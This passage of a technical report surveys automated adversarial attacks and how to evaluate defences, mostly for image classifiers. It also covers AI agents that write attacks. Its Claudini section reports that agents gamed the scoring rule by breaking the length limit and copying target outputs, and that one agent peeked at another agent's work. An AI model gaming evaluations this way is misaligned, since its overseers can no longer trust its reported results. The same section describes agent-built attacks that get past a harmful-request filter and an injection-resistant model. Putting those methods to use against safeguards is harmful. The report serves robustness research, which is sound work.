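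The improvements came mainly on detectors, random defences and defences that mask gradients, and all three parts of the search space contributed. In a smaller experiment on nine defences, Yao and colleagues used only FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Tuning the attacks' settings lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average compared with the best of the four at its default settings. The tuned versions of PGD typically took larger steps and more of them. On one defence, accuracy under the best attack fell from 35.0% to 17.3%, so researchers who had left PGD on its defaults would have overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by a factor of two, even with no mistake in their code.

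The choice of loss added another 3.0 points on average. Cross-entropy, the usual default, appeared less often in the winning attacks than the DLR or hinge loss.

Yao and colleagues also say that the attacks they found are typically twice as fast as AutoAttack when the two are about equally strong, but this excludes the time spent searching for them. On one of the RobustBench models, AutoAttack took 818 minutes and the new attack took 226, but finding the new attack took another 761. With the search included, Adaptive AutoAttack was slower than AutoAttack on all 24 defences, so the faster attacks save time only if they are run repeatedly.

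### How the budget changes the answer

Each attack has a time limit per image, normally between 0.5 and 3 seconds depending on the size of the model. If an attack exceeds the limit, the software stops the trial and gives it a score of minus infinity. This limits the total search time but also excludes any attack that needs longer.

The effect was dramatic for an adversarially trained version of Xiao and colleagues' network:

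| | AutoAttack | 1-second limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Attack time | 157 minutes | 100 minutes | 2,280 minutes |
| Search time | None | 179 minutes | 1,548 minutes |

With a one-second limit, the search selected three versions of Auto-PGD. With a 30-second limit, it selected NES, which doesn't depend on the model's misleading gradients. The longer search and attack together took more than two and a half days on a single graphics card.

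The 63.56% would not have looked suspicious. AutoAttack gave nearly the same figure, and three independent runs of the search gave 62.62%, 62.31% and 63.56%. The runs agreed because they all had the same time limit. Repeating a search can show how much chance affects it, but can't find an attack that its settings always rule out.

Small changes to the budget are no better as a check. When Yao and colleagues halved the initial sample to 50 pictures, which halves the search time, average robust accuracy on eight defences rose only from 9.96% to 10.12%. They left out the network shown in the table because its results varied too much. In another test, they quadrupled the search space by adding useless attacks and losses. The average rose to 10.30%, and increasing the number of trials from 64 to 96 brought it back to 9.97%. The search is therefore fairly stable as long as a strong attack fits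 within the time limit.

Using a longer sequence of attacks can also help. On the defence that rejects low-confidence inputs, eight attacks reduced robust accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 39.54% for three. On most defences, the later attacks add little. If no candidate attack succeeds on any of the remaining images, the tie-breaker alone determines the next attack, so some sequences end with an attack as weak as FGSM.

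### Comparison with attacks made by hand

Yao and colleagues compared three of their results with attacks that experts had designed for the same defences:

| Defence | Robust accuracy, attack by hand | Robust accuracy, Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of inputs with low confidence | 31.6% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks |
| Xiao and colleagues' network, with adversarial training, at 8/255 | 0.16% | 2.31%, with NES removed |
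| Hu and colleagues' detector | 0% | 3.07% |

The low-confidence defence's inventors had attacked it with a method written for the purpose and some black-box attacks. Their method uses backtracking, which the search space lacked. The search still found a similar loss, combined it with Square Attack and, given enough attacks, got a lower score than the inventors had.

Tramèr and colleagues had already broken Xiao and colleagues' defence with NES, so Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search space to see what the search could do without the experts' solution. The search found three versions of Square Attack that were nearly as good.

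To attack Hu and colleagues' detector, Tramèr and colleagues had used PGD to find an adversarial example, then moved along the line between it and the original picture. The tool's search space doesn't include that second step. The tool chose PGD with a weak loss, which worked because it didn't make the classifier suspiciously confident. The hand-made attack was stronger, but the tool's result of 3.07% is low enough to show a developer that the defence doesn't work.

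Parts missing from the search space matter more when everything else in it fails. The 63.56% result shows what this would look like, since the time limit had in effect removed NES. A user would think the model was moderately robust and have no reason to keep searching. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their search space is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new types of attack, which in 2021 they considered out of reach for fully automated methods.

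Other programs have since searched for new attack algorithms. *ARMOR++* (2026), a system that attacks deepfake detectors, cites two of them, AutoDA and L-AutoDA, which evolve attacks that use only the target model's decisions. In *ARMOR++*, a language model adjusts the settings and mix of several image attacks while they run. An AI agent can do more because it can write new code.

### Agents and real research code

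An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and choose its next action based on the results. In principle it could read an unfamiliar defence and write an attack for it, as an expert would. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on this task with 75 defences for image classifiers. Fifty-one are implementations from real research projects, and the other 24 are published defences rewritten for a Google course to be as easy as possible to analyse.

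To find the real defences, Carlini and colleagues searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded over ten years to arXiv, a preprint server. They found 211 distinct defences with public code, but couldn't get most of them to run after a few hours' work on each. That left 46 papers, some with more than one implementation. The benchmark therefore leaves out the code that is hardest to get working, which an agent would presumably find hard too.

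The agent receives the defence's source code, a working way to compute its predictions, 1,000 pictures and a limit on pixel changes. It must return an altered version of each picture within that limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. There is no limit on computing time or failed attempts.

Under this rule, 100% is the wrong target, because a defence that keeps more than half of its accuracy under the best possible attack can never count as broken. The benchmark includes a few defences based on adversarial training, and some of these may be unbreakable by this standard.

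General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it got this far on the 51 real defences:

| Stage | Defences that passed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture in a standard format | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful attack of one step | 13 |
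| Extend it to many steps and break the defence | 11 |

The agent failed on 29 defences before it had attacked anything, 20 of them at the first stage. Many defences alter the picture with complicated Python code that is hard to convert into the required format. The language models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that don't exist in it.

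The later failures had more to do with the attacks themselves. In one case, the agent replaced an operation that had no derivative with a gradient it made up from the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but the gradient contained no information about how to fool the model. When the gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the paper that had already broken the defence didn't significantly improve its success rate.

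Somebody has to give Adaptive AutoAttack a working PyTorch model, and producing one was the step that most often stopped the agent. Adaptive AutoAttack's brute-force search is designed to choose a repair for a bad gradient, which the agent couldn't do. An agent could prepare the model and then run a search of this kind on it, but neither study tried this.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, reported higher scores in the version they presented at a conference that July. The table combines figures from both versions:

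| Language model | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The earlier version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on real code, giving both six and nine of the 51 defences.)

Since the course defences are based on published ones, much of the gap must come from differences in the code. In a research project, an agent has to find the few relevant lines among what may be a thousand others. Performance on the exercises also poorly predicts performance on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were almost equal on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones.

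Published attacks on these defences may have been in the training data and helped some agents. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since success rates were low and giving the agent an attack paper directly made little difference. A newer model might make better use of such a paper, so a higher score today would not necessarily mean that the agent could break a new defence.

The scores all date from 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. The project's public list of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Running the agent already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in 2025, so a developer could reasonably try one on every new defence even if it usually failed.

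### Agents that improve attack algorithms

The strongest evidence from 2026 concerns attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents tried to improve programs that search for a short piece of text that, when added to a model's input, makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. Like PGD, these white-box attacks use the model's gradients, but they choose among words or parts of words instead of adjusting pixels. The agents write only the search program, which then finds the text.

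The agent started with 33 published attacks and their results. In each round it read the earlier attempts, wrote a new version, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next version. A run lasted about 100 rounds. The researchers then tested the programs on tasks that the agent had not seen:

| Target | Success rate, best existing attack | Success rate, best agent-written attack |
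|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter for harmful requests | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input | 82% | 100% |

For the filter, the agent worked on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested its programs on 40 others. A second, independent run reached 75% with a very different program, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky idea.

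The agents never worked on Meta-SecAlign. They developed their attacks on three unrelated models, using random outputs as targets, and the same attacks then succeeded on all 50 test cases. This shows that agents can produce stronger general-purpose attacks, which could replace old ones in a fixed suite, but it isn't an example of designing an attack for a particular defence. Only the experiment on the filter tested whether an agent could adapt to the model it was attacking.

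*Claudini* also compares the agents with an automated search more like Yao and colleagues'. Optuna, a program for tuning settings, ran 100 trials on each of 25 published attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best result by its sixth experiment. On unseen targets, its best program had an average loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for a leading attack tuned by Optuna (lower is better for the attacker). But Optuna could change only the settings within each attack. Adaptive AutoAttack can also swap losses, alter the model and combine several attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would beat such a search.

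The agents made most of their progress by combining published methods and tuning the results. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithms, and the few original ideas were mostly ways to restart a stuck search. The agents also relied heavily on the published attacks. When they started with only one of them and internet access, the best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Like Adaptive AutoAttack, these agents work best when people supply a good collection of components, although the agents have more freedom to change them.

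How agents compare with human experts is less clear. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that skilled people routinely outperform automated attacks on language models through creative trial and error. *Claudini* compares its agents only with other automated attacks. The agents beat all of them, which is a real advance, but this doesn't show that an expert given a week with the same model would do worse.

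### Agents that exploit the scoring rule

An agent that can rewrite the attack may improve its score without improving the attack. This happened late in one of *Claudini*'s runs on the filter. After about 95 versions, Claude began making the added text longer than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds and starting each search from the best text found earlier. The training loss fell sharply, but the attack did no better on new targets.

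GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The added text was longer than the random output it had to produce, so the agent copied the output into the text. The shortcut gave the lowest loss of any method on that task, even on unseen targets, but did worse than the tuned older attacks on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers told the agent not to use it and left it out of the main comparison. In another run, the same agent looked at a second agent's work on the same computers and tried to build on it. The researchers stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point.

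In *Claudini*, people chose the tasks, switched the target model when progress stalled, ruled out shortcuts and ran the final tests, although the paper describes its loop as having no human in it. Without the tests on unseen targets, the exploits on the filter would have looked like progress.

Some newer systems give part of this supervision to another agent. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which searches for attacks on AI agents, has a separate critic review the log every ten rounds. The critic looks for repeated tricks and for successes that fooled only the judge. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second agent inspect each program that passes its evaluation. If the agent finds that a program exploits the scoring rule, the system doesn't build later versions from that program. The inspecting agent can make mistakes, so an independent test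 is still necessary.

The need is greater because these systems have no fixed list of permitted changes. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent may rewrite any part of the attack program, and the system keeps or reverts each change based on a score from several AI judges. Adaptive AutoAttack can't inflate its results in this way, because it can only choose from its lists and counts only adversarial examples that work on the original model.

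Some of the behaviour that *Claudini* counts as cheating would be acceptable in a robustness evaluation. Trying many random seeds or starting from an earlier success is a problem for researchers who want a better general algorithm. For somebody testing one defence, an adversarial example found that way is valid if it stays within the threat model. Making the added text too long would still be cheating, just as changing a pixel by 9/255 would be when the limit is 8/255. For image classifiers, a short program written by someone other than the agent can check an adversarial example by measuring each change and running the image through the original model.

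## Which results of an earlier evaluation can be reused?

Adaptive AutoAttack's longest search and attack together took more than two and a half days on one defended network, so few developers will want to start from scratch whenever they change a model. Claim 4 of IBM's patent application, by Sinn and colleagues, covers starting an evaluation with "partial inputs from a previous evaluation", but the application gives no rule for when such a start is valid. Read literally, the phrase covers only inputs, such as the test data, the threat model and the hyperparameters. The earlier run's outputs are more useful, including adversarial examples, the list of images on which the attacks failed, settings that worked, diagnoses of gradient masking and surrogate models.

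A stored adversarial example shows that a particular model mislabels a particular picture, and anyone can check this again with one forward pass. Survival is only a record that certain attacks failed on a certain model. Once the model changes, the only way to check it is to attack again. For models that make no random choices, this leads to the following rules:

| Stored item | New attack, same model | New weights | New preprocessing or other defence | New threat model |
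|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Keep | Recheck | Recheck | Measure against the new limits |
| Survival | Keep for the old attacks only | Discard | Discard | Discard |
| Tuned settings | Try first | Try first | Try first | Try first |
| Diagnosis of masking | Keep | Repeat the numerical checks | Repeat | Repeat |
| Surrogate model | Keep | Rebuild from the new weights | Rebuild | Keep |

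### A new attack, then new weights

Suppose a model classifies 880 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and an earlier evaluation broke 400 of those 880. The model's robust accuracy is then at most 48%. When a new attack comes out, the pipeline only has to run it on the remaining 480 pictures, because the other 400 already count as broken. If the new attack breaks 60 more, the upper bound falls to 42%.

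The 480 had withstood only the attacks tried on them, and any published robust accuracy likewise covers only the attacks used to measure it. The defences DiffPure and GDMP clean up each picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attacked both again, using exact gradients through the whole defence and averaging over its random choices. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from a claimed 70.64% to 55.96%, and GDMP's from 90.10% to 40.97%.

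Now suppose the developer retrains the model from the example. The pipeline has 460 stored adversarial examples and 420 survivors.

1. It classifies all 1,000 unaltered pictures again. Suppose the new model gets the same 880 right.
2. It passes the 460 stored examples through the new model. Suppose 300 still work. Robust accuracy is then at most 58%.
3. It runs every attack, old and new, on the remaining 580 pictures. Suppose this breaks 50 of the 420 old survivors and 120 of the 160 pictures whose stored example had stopped working. Robust accuracy is now at most 41%.

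A pipeline that trusted the old survivals would attack only the 160 pictures in step 3 and report 46%.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured how often a picture that withstood an attack on one model was broken on its replacement. They considered every way of replacing one of seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with a more robust one from the same set. In each case, between roughly 2% and 6% of the 2,000 test pictures went from unbroken to broken. One replacement lowered the error rate under attack from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 pictures, because 144 went from broken to unbroken and 126 went the other way. They used a single attack, Auto-PGD with 50 steps, so a stronger one might have broken some of those 126 pictures on the old model too.

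Retraining the same network can reduce its robustness far more. In one experiment, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned a robust model with a method designed to preserve an older model's correct answers on unaltered pictures. The error rate on unaltered pictures fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, but the error rate under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. A developer who checked only accuracy on unaltered pictures would have seen an improvement and might have reused the old robustness results.

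Steps 1 and 2 take 1,460 forward passes, fewer than the 5,000 queries Square Attack makes on a single picture that survives it, but they don't save much time. AutoAttack's first attack would probably have broken most of the 300 pictures anyway, at 100 gradient steps each, or 30,000 in total, whereas the 410 pictures that survive to the end need about 1,900 each, or nearly 780,000 in total. A better reason to keep old adversarial examples is that some come from long searches or an expert's work, and a standard run might not find them again.

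### Replaying old examples against a new defence

Suppose the developer puts an input filter in front of the original model instead of retraining it. The model still assigns the same labels to the unaltered pictures, but 360 of the 460 stored adversarial examples no longer work. Replaying all 460 gives a robust accuracy of 78%, up from 42%. This is a valid but very loose upper bound, because none of the attacks was designed to get past the filter.

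The same thing would happen with the two-pixel classifier and its rounding filter if the stored example were $(0.576, 0.53)$. The filter corrects that mistake, so it would look like a successful defence, although $(0.57, 0.53)$ still fools the filtered classifier.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes this kind of replay as a common way to evaluate defences, but notes that a defended model can pass merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the original model. A replay is still a sensible first test. If most of the old examples still work, the developer learns within seconds that the defence is weak. If they stop working, the developer has to run a new adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues compare to the final evaluation on test data in ordinary machine learning.

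Some datasets consist entirely of stored attacks. Armory includes APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of scenes containing printed adversarial patches. The patches are fixed, so nobody can adapt them to a new defence. A later dataset, DAPRICOT, replaces the printed patches with green screens like those in Armory's pedestrian videos, so an attacker can design a new patch for each defence.

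A stored example can also be the starting point for a new attack, as long as the software measures the permitted change from the *original* picture. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because their code ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's limit from the previous one's output. After $k$ attacks, a pixel could have changed by up to $k$ times the permitted 8/255.

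### Settings, diagnoses and surrogates

Reusing settings from an earlier evaluation can't cause a failed attack to be counted as a success, because the pipeline checks every adversarial example on the model. But the attack can fail on images where better settings would have succeeded. The pipeline should therefore try the old settings first, then search for better ones.

Reuse can save a lot of time within a single evaluation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes a program that is separate from Yao and colleagues' tool, despite the similar name. The program chooses where to start each attack using similarities observed among the starting points of adversarial examples for the same defence. It also stops attacking pictures that seem hard to attack. On nearly 50 defended models, it needed about a tenth as many iterations as existing methods and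 gave lower robust accuracy in every case. The pictures it abandons count as having withstood the attack, despite receiving less of the attack budget than the others. If the record includes the number of steps used on each picture, a later run can start with the abandoned ones.

Whether a diagnosis of gradient masking still holds after retraining depends on what causes the masking. If a filter rounds the pixels, its derivative is zero whatever the classifier's weights are, so the diagnosis still holds. But if the gradient vanishes because the scores are very large, as in the two-pixel classifier with its scores multiplied by 1,000, retraining can remove the problem or create it in a model that didn't have it.

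Testing the attack's strength gives an even more specific result. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a close copy of the defence, modified so that it has an adversarial example, and checking whether the attack finds that example. A pass applies only to that attack and that defence, so the evaluator has to repeat the test if either changes.

A surrogate contains a copy of the model's old weights. It can still generate adversarial examples after the model is retrained, but a surrogate built from the new weights will usually generate better ones, so the pipeline should store the instructions for building it. Zhang and colleagues attacked a defence that combines the outputs of several layers with an unusual voting rule. They replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that version and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the original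 defence. On CIFAR-10, this reduced robust accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. Anyone who retrains the defence can make the same replacement. A BPDA stand-in trained to imitate an input filter remains usable when the classifier's weights change, but not when the filter does.

### When the threat model changes

An adversarial example found at a limit of 4/255 is also valid at 8/255, but one found at 8/255 is valid at 4/255 only if its largest change is no more than 4/255. If the pipeline has stored the largest change in each example, it can select those that are valid at the lower limit without running the model.

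Changing the type of distance usually rules out more examples. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74,$$

which is far too much if the new threat model sets an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

An image that an attack failed on at a perturbation limit of 8/255 may still be vulnerable at 4/255, because an attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, and a search confined to the smaller region may find it. A certificate of robustness at 8/255 does carry over to 4/255, since every perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

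Whether a result can be reused also depends on the attacker's aim and knowledge. A successful untargeted attack counts as a successful targeted one only if the model gives the required label. An example found by a white-box attack shows that the model makes a mistake, but it doesn't show that a black-box attacker could have found it.

### Accumulated successes against randomised models

Worst-case scoring keeps every success permanently. This is correct if the model always gives the same label to the same picture. Suppose instead that a randomised model mislabels a certain altered picture 5% of the time. If the pipeline tries the picture once, it has a 5% chance of recording it as broken. If it tries 20 times and keeps any success, the chance is

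$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If a model mislabelled every picture 5% of the time, independently on each try and with or without an attack, its accuracy on any one try would be 95%. But a pipeline that counted the attack as successful if any try produced a wrong label would report 36% accuracy after 20 tries. After 100 tries it would report an attack success rate of over 99%, even though the attack hadn't improved.

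The number of tries can grow without anyone noticing. Every attack in a suite adds at least one, an attack that stops at the first wrong label may add one at each step, and each repeated evaluation adds more. Rechecking the stored examples with new random choices removes the bias from these repeated tries. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) did this with examples from an attack called DiffAttack on a defence that cleans up pictures by a random process. Robust accuracy was substantially higher in the recheck than in the original attack run. A recheck with a single random draw can be very unstable, so the study also used 50 draws per picture, which was still much faster than running the attack again.

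The evaluation should use random draws the same way the deployed model does. If the deployed model draws once and mislabels an altered picture 40% of the time, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time. A majority vote over 50 draws would be wrong only about 6% of the time, so using one in the evaluation would greatly understate the attacker's success rate. Averaging the success rate over many single draws avoids this. Zhang and colleagues report the mean of ten runs. They also attack pictures that the model mislabels before any attack, since one wrong draw doesn't mean the model usually mislabels the picture.

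Keeping the first success can also make an attack weaker. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AutoAttack decides from a single evaluation whether an image is adversarial. It may therefore keep an image that fooled the model by luck and stop before finding one that fools it reliably. The paper's modified version evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one on which the model is least accurate, which raised the success rate on diffusion-based defences by up to 10 percentage points. The 20 evaluations used to choose an example shouldn't also determine its score. If four candidates each fool the model half the time, the model's measured accuracy on the one that does best over 20 evaluations will be just under 40% on average, and new evaluations are needed to show that the true figure is 50%.

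Accumulated successes are a fair measure if the attacker can keep trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If the model labels the picture correctly with probability $p$, it withstands $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. The threat model therefore has to specify $N$, and the pipeline has to use the same $N$ for every model it compares.

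Lucas and colleagues recommend also evaluating a version of the defence that uses the same random numbers for every prediction. That version always gives the same label for the same input, so the rules for ordinary models apply. But its results can't be reused for the randomised version. Under Auto-PGD, DiffPure had 67% robust accuracy with fixed noise and 88% with new noise for each prediction.

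### Saving and resuming

AutoAttack has an option for resuming an interrupted run. It saves a file with the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, the names of the finished attacks and a flag for each picture that is still unbroken. When the user restarts the program with this file, it is supposed to skip the finished attacks and run the others on the unbroken pictures. If the interruption came in the middle of an attack, that attack starts again. (At least one published copy of the code appears to have a bug that prevents resuming. It saves the list of attacks as a single piece of text, then compares this with a set of names, so it would reject its own files.)

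Even without the bug, the program checks only that the list of attacks is the same. The file doesn't identify the weights, the test images or $\epsilon$. If a user retrained a model and reused the file from a completed run, the program would skip every attack and print the old model's robust accuracy. The log would mention the restored file and give the largest change to any image as zero, but a user whose script extracted only the final score would see neither warning. The file also leaves out the adversarial examples, so nobody can recheck the earlier successes unless the user saved those examples separately.

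Armory saves the metrics from each run in its output folder and sets the random seed when it loads a scenario. Together with the configuration file, this helps someone repeat the run, but the metrics alone aren't enough to recheck individual images.

Claim 7 of the patent application comes closer to what a pipeline needs. It covers storing a model's robustness along with the model, test data, objective, threat model and hyperparameters that the result depends on. A working system should also record the random seeds and the versions of the attack code, preprocessing code and software libraries. For large files such as the weights, it can store a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if the contents do. The pipeline can compare hashes before reusing a result. Saving the same weights in a different format also changes the hash, but this only causes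 an unnecessary rerun.

For each picture that an attack succeeded on, the pipeline should save the adversarial example, the original picture and the attack that produced the example. The application's evaluation summary already includes the origin of each example. The pipeline should save the pixel values unrounded, because saving to an ordinary image file rounds each one to the nearest 1/255, which can undo an attack that stopped just past the decision boundary. For each picture that no attack succeeded on, the pipeline should save the list of attacks tried and the budget of each.

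Stanislav Fort, an inventor of the defence that Zhang and colleagues attacked, found the bug in how their code measured the limit. Zhang and colleagues split the corrected code into two scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the final adversarial examples. The second only loads those examples and tests them against the original defence and data. It can also recheck them whenever the model changes.

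## How do automated attacks fail, and can the software notice?

When an attack doesn't change a model's classification of an image, there may be no adversarial example for that image, or the attack may have failed to find one. Both cases count the same in the score. Software can only look for signs of failure in how the attack behaved.

### How a vulnerable picture survives

| Failure | What happens |
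|---|---|
| Unusable gradients | The gradient is zero, undefined or so noisy that following it doesn't raise the loss |
| A loss that does not track success | The loss rises but the label stays correct |
| Too few steps | The attack stops while the loss is still rising |
| A bad step size | Short steps don't get far enough, and long ones jump back and forth over the best point |
| A poor starting point | The attack climbs a low peak in the loss and misses a higher one, or starts too far away to reach it |
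| A discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later picture that the model labels correctly |
| The wrong target | The attack fools a surrogate but not the defended model |

These failures often combine. In the two-pixel classifier, the picture is $(0.60, 0.50)$ and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03. Ten steps of 0.003 take the attack from the picture to $(0.57, 0.53)$, which the model labels "dog". If the same attack starts at $(0.63, 0.47)$, the worst corner of the permitted region, its ten steps only return it to the original picture. Longer steps, more steps or a different start would each have made the attack succeed.

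Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) report in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including ART, can discard adversarial examples it has found. When they repeated one published evaluation, the attack found and then discarded adversarial examples for 23 of 100 pictures.

### Two of the thirteen broken defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined the evaluations of thirteen defences and described how they found the fault in each. One of the defences, by Pang and colleagues, trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels, which is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. Nothing in the design seemed likely to mask gradients, and Pang and colleagues had tried many attacks.

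Two of the published results looked odd, though. At a limit of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%. An attack that started at the original picture also did better than PGD, which differs only in starting at a random point nearby. Both attacks had taken just ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, which can move a pixel by no more than $\epsilon$ in total. PGD could therefore use all its steps undoing a bad random start, as it does in the two-pixel classifier.

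Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack a little at a time, with a limit of 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as published | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the survivors | 5% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The other attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the model already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Running PGD beyond 250 steps made no difference, so by the usual test it had converged. Yet every picture that PGD had failed to make the model mislabel by then had an adversarial example.

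The second case is asymmetrical adversarial training, a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The defence adds a detector for each label to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier labels a picture "dog", the dog detector scores the picture, and the defence rejects it if the score is too low.

Yin and colleagues' own attack first changed the classifier's label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. If the classifier output "dog" but the horse detector had the highest score, the attack used its permitted change to raise the horse detector's score, although only the dog detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time, pushed the classifier to that label and then raised the score of that label's detector. This reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with thresholds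 that reject 5% of unaltered pictures.

Another version of the defence has no separate classifier and outputs the label whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack raised the highest wrong score. For an image of a cat, if cat scores 5 and dog scores 3, adding 4 to both raises the highest wrong score from 3 to 7, but the output is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead used the target label's score minus the highest other score as the loss, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

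This kind of fault is hard to spot. The gradients were informative and the original loss was close to the right one, so only someone who compared the loss with the defence's decision rule would have seen the problem.

### Comparisons that should come out one way

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist includes several tests that software can run without information about how the defence works. Most of them compare two results, one of which should be higher than the other. If the order is wrong, at least one attack is faulty.

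A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a gradient-based attack should break nearly every picture that a gradient-free attack breaks. If the gradient-free Square Attack breaks many pictures that withstood the gradient-based PGD, the model probably masks its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks picture by picture, because an average can hide the pictures on which only the gradient-free attack succeeded.

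*Keep It Real* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for defences that compress and rebuild each picture. One of them, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA. For a defence that rebuilds pictures more realistically, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or close to it, so masking alone can't explain its robustness. At 16/255, however, attacks using a BPDA stand-in were sometimes stronger, which suggests some masking at larger changes to the picture.

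If the gradient-free attack does worse, that is much weaker evidence that the gradients are sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that such attacks do badly on models that make random choices, and that they can need more than 100,000 queries, while AutoAttack allows 5,000. Some defences also target these attacks directly. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that alters the model's scores so that they consistently steer the search in the wrong direction. Averaging over many queries doesn't correct this, since the error isn't random. In the paper's tests, the defence held up better than two rivals against two adaptive attacks. If a model combined such a defence with masked gradients, both kinds of attack could fail, and comparing their results would not reveal the problem.

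Another test is to allow the attacker very large changes. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can turn every picture the same grey. The model gives that grey picture a single label, so with ten equally common labels its accuracy can't exceed 10%. At a limit of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other, and accuracy should fall to zero.

An ensemble by Verma and Swami failed this test in its own paper, keeping nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5. Verma and Swami took the curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy had fallen steeply as the limit grew. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. They brought accuracy below 20% at a limit of 0.031 by removing the unnecessary operations and switching to a loss on the raw scores. They then brought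 it below 5%, compared with a reported 57%, by targeting each wrong label, trying five random starts and keeping any success found midway through the attack.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballots, reports a more recent warning sign. A version of PGD with momentum left one network with 16% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 255/255. The researchers concluded that the network masked its gradients when the attack used cross-entropy loss, and they refined Auto-PGD to get around the masking.

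Carlini and colleagues suggest testing for convergence by doubling the number of steps. If the longer attack fools the model on more images, the shorter one stopped too soon. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some evaluations have needed a million. An attack can also stop improving even though it would succeed from other starting points, as happened with Pang and colleagues' ensemble.

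Several comparisons that take less computation work the same way. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, a larger perturbation limit should never make an attack less successful, and trying 10,000 random changes to a picture should rarely produce an adversarial example that a white-box attack missed.

An adaptive attack should also clearly beat one that ignores the defence. One defence randomly mixes each picture with others. Its accuracy was about 57% under its inventors' adaptive attack and 63.4% under an ordinary one, and this small gap made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. The adaptive attack had averaged the changes produced by several separate attacks, none of which worked. Averaging the gradient at every step instead lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

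### Six indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned advice of this kind into code. They propose six indicators, each tied to a known failure and a remedy:

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Remedy |
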